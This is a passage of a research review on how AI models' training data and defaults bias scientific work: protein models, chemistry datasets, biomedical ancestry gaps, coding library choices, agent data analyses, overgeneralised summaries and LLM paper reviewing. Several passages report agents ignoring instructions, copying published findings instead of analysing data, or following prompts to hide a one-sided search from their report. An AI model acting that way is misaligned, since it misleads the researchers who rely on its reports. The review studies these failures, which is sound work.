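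In a partial counterexample, *HyperMPNN* reports that an ESM model redesigned proteins from heat-loving organisms while closely preserving their original mix of amino acids. ProteinMPNN, a different kind of model that chooses a sequence to fit a given three-dimensional shape, lost the original mix and produced almost the same one for heat-loving organisms as for *E. coli*. The overall mix is a crude measure, since a protein can keep it and still lose the particular amino acids that make it stable. But the result suggests that the loss depends on the design method as well as the training data.

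### Corrections for protein models

The thesis *Re-examining Metrics for Success in Machine Learning* (Ding, 2024) also tests a correction, in which an additional model adjusts the protein model's likelihoods for the species bias. This reduced the losses in heat and salt tolerance. The correction treats the problem as a preference, because it changes only the score, not the protein model's weights.

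In *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025) gave a model more training on neglected proteins. They also compared models' predictions with the results of 217 experiments in which biologists had mutated a protein and measured how well the new versions worked. Predictions were poor when a model assigned the original protein a low likelihood. They improved as likelihood rose, but only up to a point, and some larger models did badly on proteins with very high likelihoods.

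For each experiment, they further trained a copy of ESM-2, with 650 million parameters, on up to 1,000 sequences resembling the original protein. They then measured how well the model's ranking of the mutations matched the laboratory ranking. These are the average correlations over five kinds of property, such as stability and binding:

| Version of ESM-2 | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.419 |
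| Extra training only for proteins with a likelihood score below −1.4 | 0.443 |
| Extra training for every protein | 0.377 |

The extra data helped with proteins the model had scored as unlikely, as one would expect if there were a gap in the model's knowledge, but hurt with proteins it already scored as likely. The benefit in the second row may be somewhat overstated, because Gordon and colleagues chose the −1.4 cut-off from eleven values by comparing results on the same experiments.

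Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, studied viral proteins, which are underrepresented in training data. In ESM models' internal representations, viral proteins lay between familiar cellular proteins and random sequences. Larger models narrowed the distance from cellular proteins, but more for some virus families than for others. A simple classifier could still identify viral proteins from the representations, using more than the low likelihood the models assigned them. A low likelihood therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned nothing specific about a protein.

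Newer models also learn from broader data. ESMC, a recent member of the ESM family, learned from about 2.8 billion protein sequences, including some from organisms in extreme environments, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). Broader coverage should help with neglected species, but if common species still make up the same share of the data, a model could still score their versions of a protein higher.

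### Chemists' habits and the data they leave

In biology it is hard to tell whether researchers favor a subject out of habit or for a good reason. Chemistry provides a clearer case, because chemists can run the experiments that others avoided. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues ran such experiments on crystals that form when a metal oxide grows around an organic molecule called an amine. Different amines produce different structures, so a chemist looking for new materials has reason to try many.

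The published record shows little such variety. A database of crystal structures contained 5,010 of these compounds, made with 415 amines. The 70 most popular amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures. Chemists also tended to repeat the same reaction conditions. Laboratory notebooks showed that three students had carried out 557 experiments over three years, almost all at pH 8, the value in the first published recipe.

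To check whether popular amines work better or are easier to buy, the researchers bought 55 amines, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 were absent from the database. All were available from major suppliers, with no significant difference in price. A program then chose the pH and the amount of amine at random, within physically reasonable limits, for 548 experiments, about ten per amine. At least one experiment produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the other 28 (75%).

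This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if popular amines worked better. Given the stated margins of error, the popular amines probably had a true advantage of no more than about 12 percentage points, which is far too small to explain why 70 amines dominate the database.

The researchers then tested whether the habits affect a model. They trained small classifiers, which are much simpler than language models, to predict whether a reaction would produce a good crystal. One training set came from the students' notebooks and the other from the random experiments. They tested the classifiers on 110 new random reactions with 11 amines that neither set contained.

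| | Human-chosen reactions | Random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions in the training set | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy on the new reactions | 69% | 79% |
| Share of successful reactions that the model predicted | 46% | 85% |
| Amines with a successful reaction that the model predicted (of 7) | 5 | 7 |

Only 41 of the 110 reactions succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on the students' reactions did only slightly better. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted failure for all 23 and was wrong on 16.

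Both training sets contained the same 37 amines, so the difference comes from the pH and quantities, not the popularity of the amines. The test somewhat favored the random training set because the test reactions were also random. A chemist who only wanted to repeat reactions near pH 8 might have done well with the students' data. For two amines in a later round of experiments, the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 reactions against 12 in 20. However, it made no predictions for six other amines, and the model trained on random data found at least one successful reaction for each of them.

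*Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls choosing familiar conditions and easily available reagents a rational way for a chemist to raise the chance of success. But when thousands of chemists make the same choice, a model has almost nothing else to learn from.

The experiment doesn't show what a large language model would propose. One way to find out would be to compare how often each chemical element appears in the model's proposals, in published papers and in a database of computed compounds. If lithium appeared in 25% of the model's proposals, 12% of papers and 8% of computed compounds, the model would be exaggerating a preference already present in the papers. But the computed figure is not a neutral standard either, because large databases of this kind started mainly from crystals that chemists had already made.

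### Missing information about people

Biomedical models learn from molecular data about people as well as from text. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,719 publications from 2015 to 2024 in "omics", fields that measure many molecules at once, such as all of a person's genes or proteins. It found that 2.7% reported participants' ancestry or ethnicity.

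| Field | What it measures | Share reporting ancestry or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Genomics | DNA | 6.1% |
| Microbiome research | Microbes in the body | 3.2% |
| Epigenomics | Chemical marks that regulate genes | 2.5% |
| Proteomics | Proteins | 0.9% |
| Transcriptomics | Gene activity | 0.7% |

The share rose from 2.0% in 2015–2019 to 3.7% in 2023–2024. The study searched only titles and abstracts for keywords, but papers often describe their participants in the methods section or a supplementary table, so the true reporting rate is probably higher, perhaps much higher. The figures for sex (3.0%) and age (4.1%) have the same weakness. The analysis still shows how rarely titles and abstracts mention these details, which matters for a language model trained on a paper's abstract but not its full text.

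Studies of the datasets themselves give stronger evidence of a gap. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which people of European ancestry made up over 78% of participants in genome-wide association studies, which search for genetic variants linked to diseases and traits. People of European ancestry make up about 16% of the world's population, so they were about 19 times as likely to be in such a study as people of other ancestry.

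Mount Sinai's *Single-Cell Atlases of the Human Body May Not Fairly Represent Global Populations* (2026) reports that three major collections of data on individual cells also overrepresented people of European ancestry and underrepresented Asian and Latino people. Many samples had no record of ancestry, and without that record developers cannot rebalance the data or check how well a model works for each group. The imbalance varies between databases. In one large archive of gene activity, both white and African American participants were common.

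The effect on predictions is clearest in polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's genetic risk of a disease:

$$S = \sum_i \beta_i g_i$$

Here g_i is the number of copies of variant i that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β_i is that variant's estimated effect. Effects estimated in European participants may be wrong for other people. Many of the variants are only markers that tend to be inherited along with the variant that causes the effect, and the strength of that association differs between populations. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues note that the scores become less accurate as a person's genetic distance from the study population grows. Dosing formulas for warfarin, a blood thinner, have a similar problem, because genetic variants that explain much of the variation in dose among Europeans explain less of it among people of African descent.

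These are simple statistical formulas, and it is less certain how much accuracy newer biomedical foundation models lose. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues knew of no benchmark designed to measure such differences between populations.

A language model can also repeat outdated claims about race. From 2009, a widely used equation for estimating kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In 2021 a US task force recommended an equation that does not use race. Many papers and teaching materials published between those years contain the old equation, so a model may have learned both and still use the old one by default. Researchers could test this by asking a model to estimate kidney function for two patients who differ only in race, and then asking which equation doctors now recommend. If the model names the new equation but adjusts the estimate for race, it is defaulting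 to the old method despite having learned about the new one.

### Choosing a remedy

The same kind of test works in other fields. A researcher could ask a model factual questions about 50 genes, some famous and some obscure, and keep only the genes on which it does equally well. The researcher would then describe a disease and ask both the model and experts which of these genes to study. If the model chose the famous genes more often than the experts did, a lack of knowledge would be an unlikely explanation.

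Giving a model the information it lacks doesn't always improve its answers. Huang and colleagues supplied abstracts about a gene and asked models to list its functions using standard terms from the Gene Ontology database. On the whole, the models found fewer of the correct terms and produced more unsupported ones than without the abstracts. In a second task, the models wrote short summaries of a gene's function. With the abstracts, these became longer and slightly less similar to the reference text, though not necessarily worse. In one example, GPT-4o added correct details from the abstracts that the short reference summary did not mention.

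When a bias is a preference, developers can address it by changing how the system chooses. Jia, Lynch and colleagues recommend listing all the options, excluding those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and choosing at random from the rest. An AI system that plans experiments could spend part of its budget on experiments chosen this way. The results, including the failures, would also provide less biased training data for later models.

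Neither remedy is enough when the data do not exist. A developer can repeat the few samples from an underrepresented population so that they count for more in training, but only collecting data from more people can add information about genetic variants that none of the sampled people carry.

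## Defaults in data analysis, code and summaries

A scientist who asks a model to analyze data usually leaves many choices open, such as which software to use, what to do with missing values and how broadly to word the conclusion. The model must make these choices, and its report may not mention them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "silent decision" for a choice that appears in a model's code but not in its written report. Some silent decisions follow from the user's prompt, but others recur whatever the user says and are closer to the scientific defaults described in the earlier sections.

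### Programming languages and libraries

Programmers usually import libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, instead of writing everything themselves. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested which libraries and languages eight models choose when the user does not specify any. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B.

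In the library test, each of the eight models answered 525 Python tasks three times. All eight relied most on the same three libraries, including NumPy, which handles numerical arrays. In 35–45% of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. These tasks often needed only simple arithmetic. The prompt told models to use at least one external library, but two of the models chose much the same libraries without that instruction.

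A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so this doesn't show that NumPy was a bad choice. Twist and colleagues also treat each model's use of only 32 to 39 libraries as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions used just 34. Their comparison of old and new libraries is more informative. Models used pandas, a data library from 2010, in 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast. When these models' training data ended, people had written far less about Polars than about pandas.

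To test languages, Twist and colleagues described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, mostly because it runs slowly, and asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model ever used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. One project was a trading platform that must react with minimal delay. Seven of the eight models wrote it mostly in Python, five of them every time. (Python is more defensible for a first prototype than for the finished platform, and the prompt asked only for initial code.)

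The models had the relevant knowledge. When asked to rank the best languages for the trading platform, seven of the eight models put C++ first and the other put Rust first. But the language a model ranked first was the one it used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. The models' choice of language is therefore a preference, and changing the prompt can shift it. The table shows how often two of the models used each language for the trading platform after the researchers added an instruction. Some answers used several languages and some contained no code.

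| Added instruction | GPT-4o-mini: Python / C++ | Qwen-2.5-Coder: Python / C++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Think step by step about the language | 9% / 88% | 27% / 89% |
| Double-check the choice of language | 7% / 66% | 6% / 35% |
| Rank the best languages first | 0% / 100% | 10% / 96% |

The instructions did not always work. For an app with a graphical interface, Qwen-2.5-Coder ranked C# first but used Dart 89% of the time. Raising the temperature helped even less. Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote every trading platform in Python at all four temperatures tested, from 0 to 1.5, so in this case the decoding settings did not turn a mild preference into a fixed one.

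The link to the training corpus is plausible but untested. Twist and colleagues note that Python didn't have the most contributors on GitHub until 2024, so an even sample of GitHub's code would be more varied than the models' output. They suspect that model developers favor Python when they assemble training data or during post-training. Ai2 did favor Python over Java in the Olmo 3 corpus, because that improved benchmark scores. The corpus could also explain why the languages models rank highest differ from the ones they use, if discussions of fast trading systems recommend C++ while most answers to requests for code are in Python. Training matched models on different proportions of each language would test both ideas.

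These defaults may matter less in existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents (models that can run code and act on the results) had proposed to 1,832 software projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang suggest that a project's context encourages broader choices, but only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to a project, so much of the variety may reflect libraries that people had already chosen. The study shows that agents can work with many libraries, but it is weaker evidence of what they would pick for a new project.

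### Four attempts at autonomous research

A default is harder to excuse when the instructions rule it out. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the research, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, carried it out. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at a conference for research with AI systems as first authors.

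Trehan and Chopra list "bias on training data" among the main problems in three of the four attempts. Claude Code kept using an outdated command for a cloud computing service, even though the instructions and documentation it was given had the current one. It was told to search for the newest version of a library for the card game Hanabi, but it skipped the search and installed a well-known older version. It also loaded a dataset of harmful requests as if it had the usual "Prompt" and "Response" columns, ignoring the dataset's actual format.

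They then moved the details about libraries out of the early plans and gave the agent documentation just before it wrote the code. This helped only partly, because after an error the agent often attributed the problem to the library and went back to the older version.

Trehan and Chopra infer the cause in a small case report with no error counts or comparison group. The inference is reasonable for the outdated command, which the agent probably learned from older text. It is less clear why the agent ignored its instructions. The report also describes agents losing track of earlier decisions as sessions grew longer, so the instructions may have lost influence as the session went on, leaving the model to fall back on its training.

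### Analyses that differ by model

Statistical analysis involves more judgement than choosing a library. In a 2018 study, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. Several groups have since run similar studies with AI agents, where they can change only the model or only the prompt.

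Results can vary even when the model and prompt stay the same. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to identify reappointments and estimate whether departments that made more appointments had a higher reappointment rate. The researchers ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature ten times, for 480 attempts in total. Runs with identical settings sometimes gave different estimates, even at a temperature of zero, mostly because the models sorted records or handled missing values differently. A difference between two models is therefore informative only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs of one model.

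Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, found differences that easily pass that test. They had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund from 2015 to 2024. One hypothesis was about market efficiency, or how fully prices reflect available information. Of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87% measured it by autocorrelation, which checks whether one price change helps predict the next. All the agents running Claude Opus 4.6 used variance ratios, which compare price movements over shorter and longer periods. Finance researchers accept both measures.

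Such choices can reverse a result. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it fell by 4.6%. Both can be true because the price per share rose. In a smaller check with OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 of 35 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A user who ran only Codex would have seen little disagreement about volume and might have taken the result as settled.

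All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend by default, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions calculated relative changes. The instructions specified an average change per year, which may have encouraged the trend line.

The Sonnet and Opus agents had the same data, instructions and software, so the difference between them must come from how Anthropic built and trained the models. The training corpus is not necessarily the cause, because the models may also differ in size and post-training. Gao and Xiao did not try to separate these causes.

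Pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave more direct evidence that training text can affect an analysis. Some agents repeated the published findings of the soccer study instead of analyzing the data. The researchers added an AI auditor, which read the full record of each run and checked that the reported numbers came from the agent's own calculations.

### Analyses that differ by prompt

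In their main experiment, Bertran and colleagues tested four models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family under five prompts. They used the soccer data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US election surveys on television news and political views. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false and one as true. The other two told the agent to search for supporting evidence, and the stronger version made this the overriding goal and told the agent not to mention it in the report.

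Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the audit. Switching from the most skeptical prompt to the one that pushed hardest for support raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Given the same prompt, the four models often produced substantially different results on the soccer and programming data but similar results on the election surveys.

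Most of the prompt's effect comes from the user asking for a one-sided search, so it is not an implicit bias in the model. However, a reader who sees only the finished report can't tell that the user asked for this. Merely stating a belief had a modest effect, as the skeptical and favorable prompts produced fairly similar support rates.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a clearer effect of stated beliefs. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave 20 Claude Code agents a short statement of one belief and another 20 the opposing one. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously, without telling it to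 reach a particular result.

In the immigration data, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points in the estimated change in welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same question, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real relation to welfare attitudes. A gap of 0.008 remained, which can only have come from the agents' choices.

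Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models in each, and then picked one of the 100 results to report. The records show that the two groups had nearly identical results after the first round. When an early model linked immigration to lower welfare support, an agent with the anti-immigration belief treated this as evidence, while an agent with the opposite belief blamed differences between countries and adjusted for them. The gap between the groups grew with each round, and again when the agents chose which result to report.

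This design may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues, since an agent that must try 100 models has many chances to favor one side. The two studies also used different models, questions and measures, so this explanation is uncertain. The gap between opposing prompts measures how far a prompt can move the result. It doesn't show what the model would conclude by default, and it isn't evidence about the training corpus.

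### Making the choices visible

Reviewing the finished reports does little to remove these differences. In Miao and colleagues' study, 137 of the 160 reports passed an AI review for major errors, and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of them. Bertran and colleagues' audit, however, reduced the effect of the one-sided prompts, because it rejected 57% of runs under the strongest prompt and 23% under the neutral one.

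Gao and Xiao had AI reviewers comment on each analysis and let the agents revise, but the spread of results hardly changed. When the agents instead saw the five top-rated reports, many copied their methods. This looks more like imitation than a judgement about the better measure, since 87% of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

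More precise instructions seem to help. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study, their estimates clustered around that team's result. This works only if the researcher already knows which choices matter.

Another approach is to run many analyses and report the whole range of results. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, which they estimate from many analyses run by agents. In the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people's choices followed the same distribution as the agents'. Selective reporting could explain the excess, but a difference in methods could too. Gao and Xiao found that agents tried a narrower range of methods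 than people do, so a result from a sound method that agents never use might look extreme.

Balaji and colleagues built software that extracts each decision from an agent's code and links it to the sentence in the report that mentions it, if there is one. A person can then review the unreported decisions without seeing how each would change the result.

### Summaries that claim too much

Models also make choices when they describe other people's findings. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it used the present tense, recommended an action, or described a whole category without specifying how many members it applied to.

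One of the original abstracts reported that, among women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The change to the present tense turns a finding about the women in the study into a claim about all such women. The summary also turns an association into a cause, which is arguably the more serious error, though the scoring system did not count it separately.

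These are the shares of texts with a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and some of the models' summaries of them:

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. In the combined analysis, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

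Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 600 model-written summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 40% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, about 76% of the models' summaries would, which is just under twice as many. The comparison covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and university press offices might write more broadly than these experts did.

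This test compares a model's claims with the wording of the original text, not with the truth, so some of the broad conclusions it counts may be well supported. It also gives a change from "was associated" to "is associated" the same weight as calling a treatment safe and effective. The results show that models change the scope of claims, but not how often this would mislead a reader.

### Where the broad wording comes from

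Popular science articles are a plausible source of overly broad summaries, because they often state findings as general facts. Scientists do this too, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have learned it from their training text. But that alone would not explain why the models differ so much. Developers draw on much of the same web text, yet Claude 2 wrote broad conclusions for 19% of the medical abstracts and Llama 3.3 for 89%.

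Post-training could account for the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, much as they seem to prefer typical ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated general scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did, and suggests this may be because developers train them to trust scientific sources. Neither study compared base models with their post-trained versions, so both explanations remain speculative. Researchers could test them by giving an open model's checkpoints the same abstract and the start of a summary, then comparing the probabilities of "lowers" and "lowered".

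The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Perhaps the most probable wording stays close to the source and random sampling introduces the broader phrasing. If broad wording were the most probable, a lower temperature should have made it more common. A low temperature is also the best-supported remedy in this study, though many chat products do not let users set it. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could instruct models to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this.

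No one seems to have repeated the test on current models. The closest evidence is *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Neither model invented or distorted anything in 75 answers, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano did so in seven. The study did not measure whether the answers made the findings sound more general than they were.

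## How models judge research papers

Conferences and journals receive more papers than their reviewers can handle, and language models now do some of the work. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after a model commented on them. A model's implicit biases can affect the reviews it helps with. It might score a paper higher because the author works at Harvard, because the paper is about viruses, or because the prose sounds confident.

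### The standard audit

Researchers test for these biases with matched prompts, in which a model reviews the same paper several times with only one detail changed, such as the author's university. Scores vary even between runs on the same text, so an audit needs many papers or many repeats.

Models usually give whole-number scores, which can hide a small preference. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, therefore also calculated a "soft" rating, which weights each possible score r by the probability the model gives it:

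$$r_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{r=1}^{10} r\,P(r)$$

If a model gives a 6 with probability 0.7 and a 7 with probability 0.3, the soft rating is 6.3. If listing a more famous university on the paper changes those probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the soft rating rises to 6.4, although the most likely score is still 6.

### Universities, gender and race

Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. The table shows how often each side got the higher score in comparisons of the same paper, for papers that ICLR had accepted:

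| Model | Whole-number scores: high-ranked / low-ranked / tie | Soft ratings: high-ranked / low-ranked / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% / 67.4% | not measured |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% / 6.2% / 78.5% | not measured |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% / 5.5% / 80.5% | 65.3% / 29.8% / 4.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% / 94.2% | 68.6% / 26.6% / 4.8% |

All nine models favored the highly ranked universities. The gaps were larger in the soft ratings, which the researchers interpret as a hidden bias that post-training may mask. But soft ratings mostly break ties. With ties excluded, Ministral favored the highly ranked university 74% of the time by whole-number scores and 72% by soft ratings, so the soft ratings don't show a stronger preference.

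Bias toward highly ranked universities can change a model's decisions. When a highly ranked university was added to papers that Gemini had rejected with no author shown, it accepted 16.7% of them. With a lower-ranked university, it accepted 10.3%. The difference of about six percentage points is the better estimate of the bias, because much of the change has nothing to do with rank.

The study also doesn't separate university rank from country. Four of the lower-ranked universities, but none of the highly ranked ones, are in Vietnam, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The invented author names also matched the country. The models may have reacted to any of these cues.

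Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing Harvard and Stanford with less prestigious public universities in the same states. GPT-4o mini judged ten papers published in *PNAS*, each under 40 invented names and all four universities. Each combination was repeated 50 times, giving 80,000 responses to each of five prompts, which covered an editor's and a reviewer's tasks. Naming a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, which only just reached statistical significance.

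Average effects of gender and race were even smaller, at most 0.3% of the quality score. One combined effect, of gender and university, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Women's rejection rate relative to men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. The nine-model study found no consistent gender preference either. GPT-4o mini slightly favored women's names, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly favored men's.

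Howell and colleagues give more emphasis to another result, that naming any author at all lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points. This comparison includes only 500 reviews of papers with no named author. At a rejection rate of about 8%, chance could shift the rate in a sample of that size by more than a percentage point.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open models on 165 ICLR papers and reported no effect of prestige. Qwen2.5-VL's scores averaged 7.44 when papers listed a prestigious university and 7.38 when they listed an invented obscure one. Pixtral Large's averaged 7.13 and 7.08. These gaps are under 1%, about what Howell and colleagues found with far more responses, so the two studies may not disagree. The models' narrow range of scores also left little room for a preference to show. Given papers without figures, the models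 gave averages between 7.0 and 7.2 to groups that human reviewers had scored from 3.4 to 6.8, much as models bunched their ratings of hypotheses.

### How human reviewers compare

Human reviewers also favor prestige. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' names lowered acceptance rates for people from top institutions. They also cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women.

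*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, between ICLR papers that were online before review and papers that were not. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post their papers online first, where reviewers can find them. Ratings rose with the reputation of the authors' institutions in both groups, but more steeply for papers that were online. From the least to the most reputable institutions, the extra rise was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a 10-point scale, depending on how the study scored the reputation of teams with several authors. The smallest estimate was not statistically significant.

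Five recent models then scored 600 of the papers in versions that differed only in a description of the author. Four of the models scored a paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous senior researcher rather than a little-known one. The difference for Claude Opus 5 was 0.5 points.

The effect looks about three times as large in the models as in human reviewers, but the two tests differ in ways that would widen the gap. The models' prompt included the famous author's citation count, over 100,000, while human reviewers had to look for the author, and many probably didn't. Authors who post early may also differ from those who don't.

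A small shift in scores matters most near the cut-off. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 borderline ICLR papers, for which a senior reviewer makes the decision. Papers with no author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than others with the same scores. Some of this gap could reflect differences in quality that the scores missed. Differences in quality can't explain the results of the model audits, where the text is identical.

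### Which topics score well

A paper's topic is harder to audit, because changing the topic changes the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, instead had two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. They used the scale of the UK's national research assessment, from 1 (nationally relevant) to 4 (world leading). Thelwall then split the articles at the median score and looked for words that were more common in one half. These are some results for GPT-OSS-120B, which read only titles and abstracts:

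| Word | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| genes | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| mice | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |

Studies of viruses, genes and cells scored above average, and studies of patients, students and survey answers scored below. Differences between journals don't fully explain this, because some of the same words also separated high and low scores within single journals. "Patients", for example, was linked to lower scores in six of the 15 journals. Style also mattered, and "we" was the word most strongly linked to a high score.

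Average scores were higher when the models read the full text instead of only the abstract, rising from 2.46 to 2.61 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2.69 to 2.94 for Gemma. With GPT-OSS-120B, machine-learning papers did better relative to other papers when the model read only the abstract, while papers on food quality did relatively better with the full text.

None of this shows that the models undervalue survey research, because the articles had no expert scores. In the UK's 2021 assessment, human experts also tended to give lower marks to education and qualitative research. If experts rated these 73,489 articles and preferred virus studies by the same margin, the models would simply agree with them. (Whether the experts are biased is another question.)

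Thelwall can still conclude that at least one of the two models is biased. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to virus research and Gemma to machine learning, so they cannot both match the same expert standard, but the data don't show which one is biased. The same reasoning applies to one model's scores for abstracts and full texts.

ICLR papers do have human scores, which let Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, compare papers about the failures and risks of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human scores. Three recent models, including GPT-5.5, scored the papers about failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. This is better evidence of a topic bias. However, the researchers first noticed the pattern in papers that models kept rejecting, and if the comparison reused those papers, the measured gap would be larger than the true one.

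### Confident and cautious prose

In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 anonymous ICLR papers in four styles while trying to keep the content fixed. Two styles imitated features of native and non-native academic English, without grammatical errors. The other two sounded more confident or more cautious, mostly through words such as "clearly" or "may". The rewrites were close to the originals in checks of meaning and vocabulary.

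Six models then reviewed the papers. None showed a significant preference between native and non-native style, but all six preferred confidence:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
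| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision because they scored nearly every paper well above the cut-off. Gemini's figures are the noisiest, since its scores for an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for most other models.

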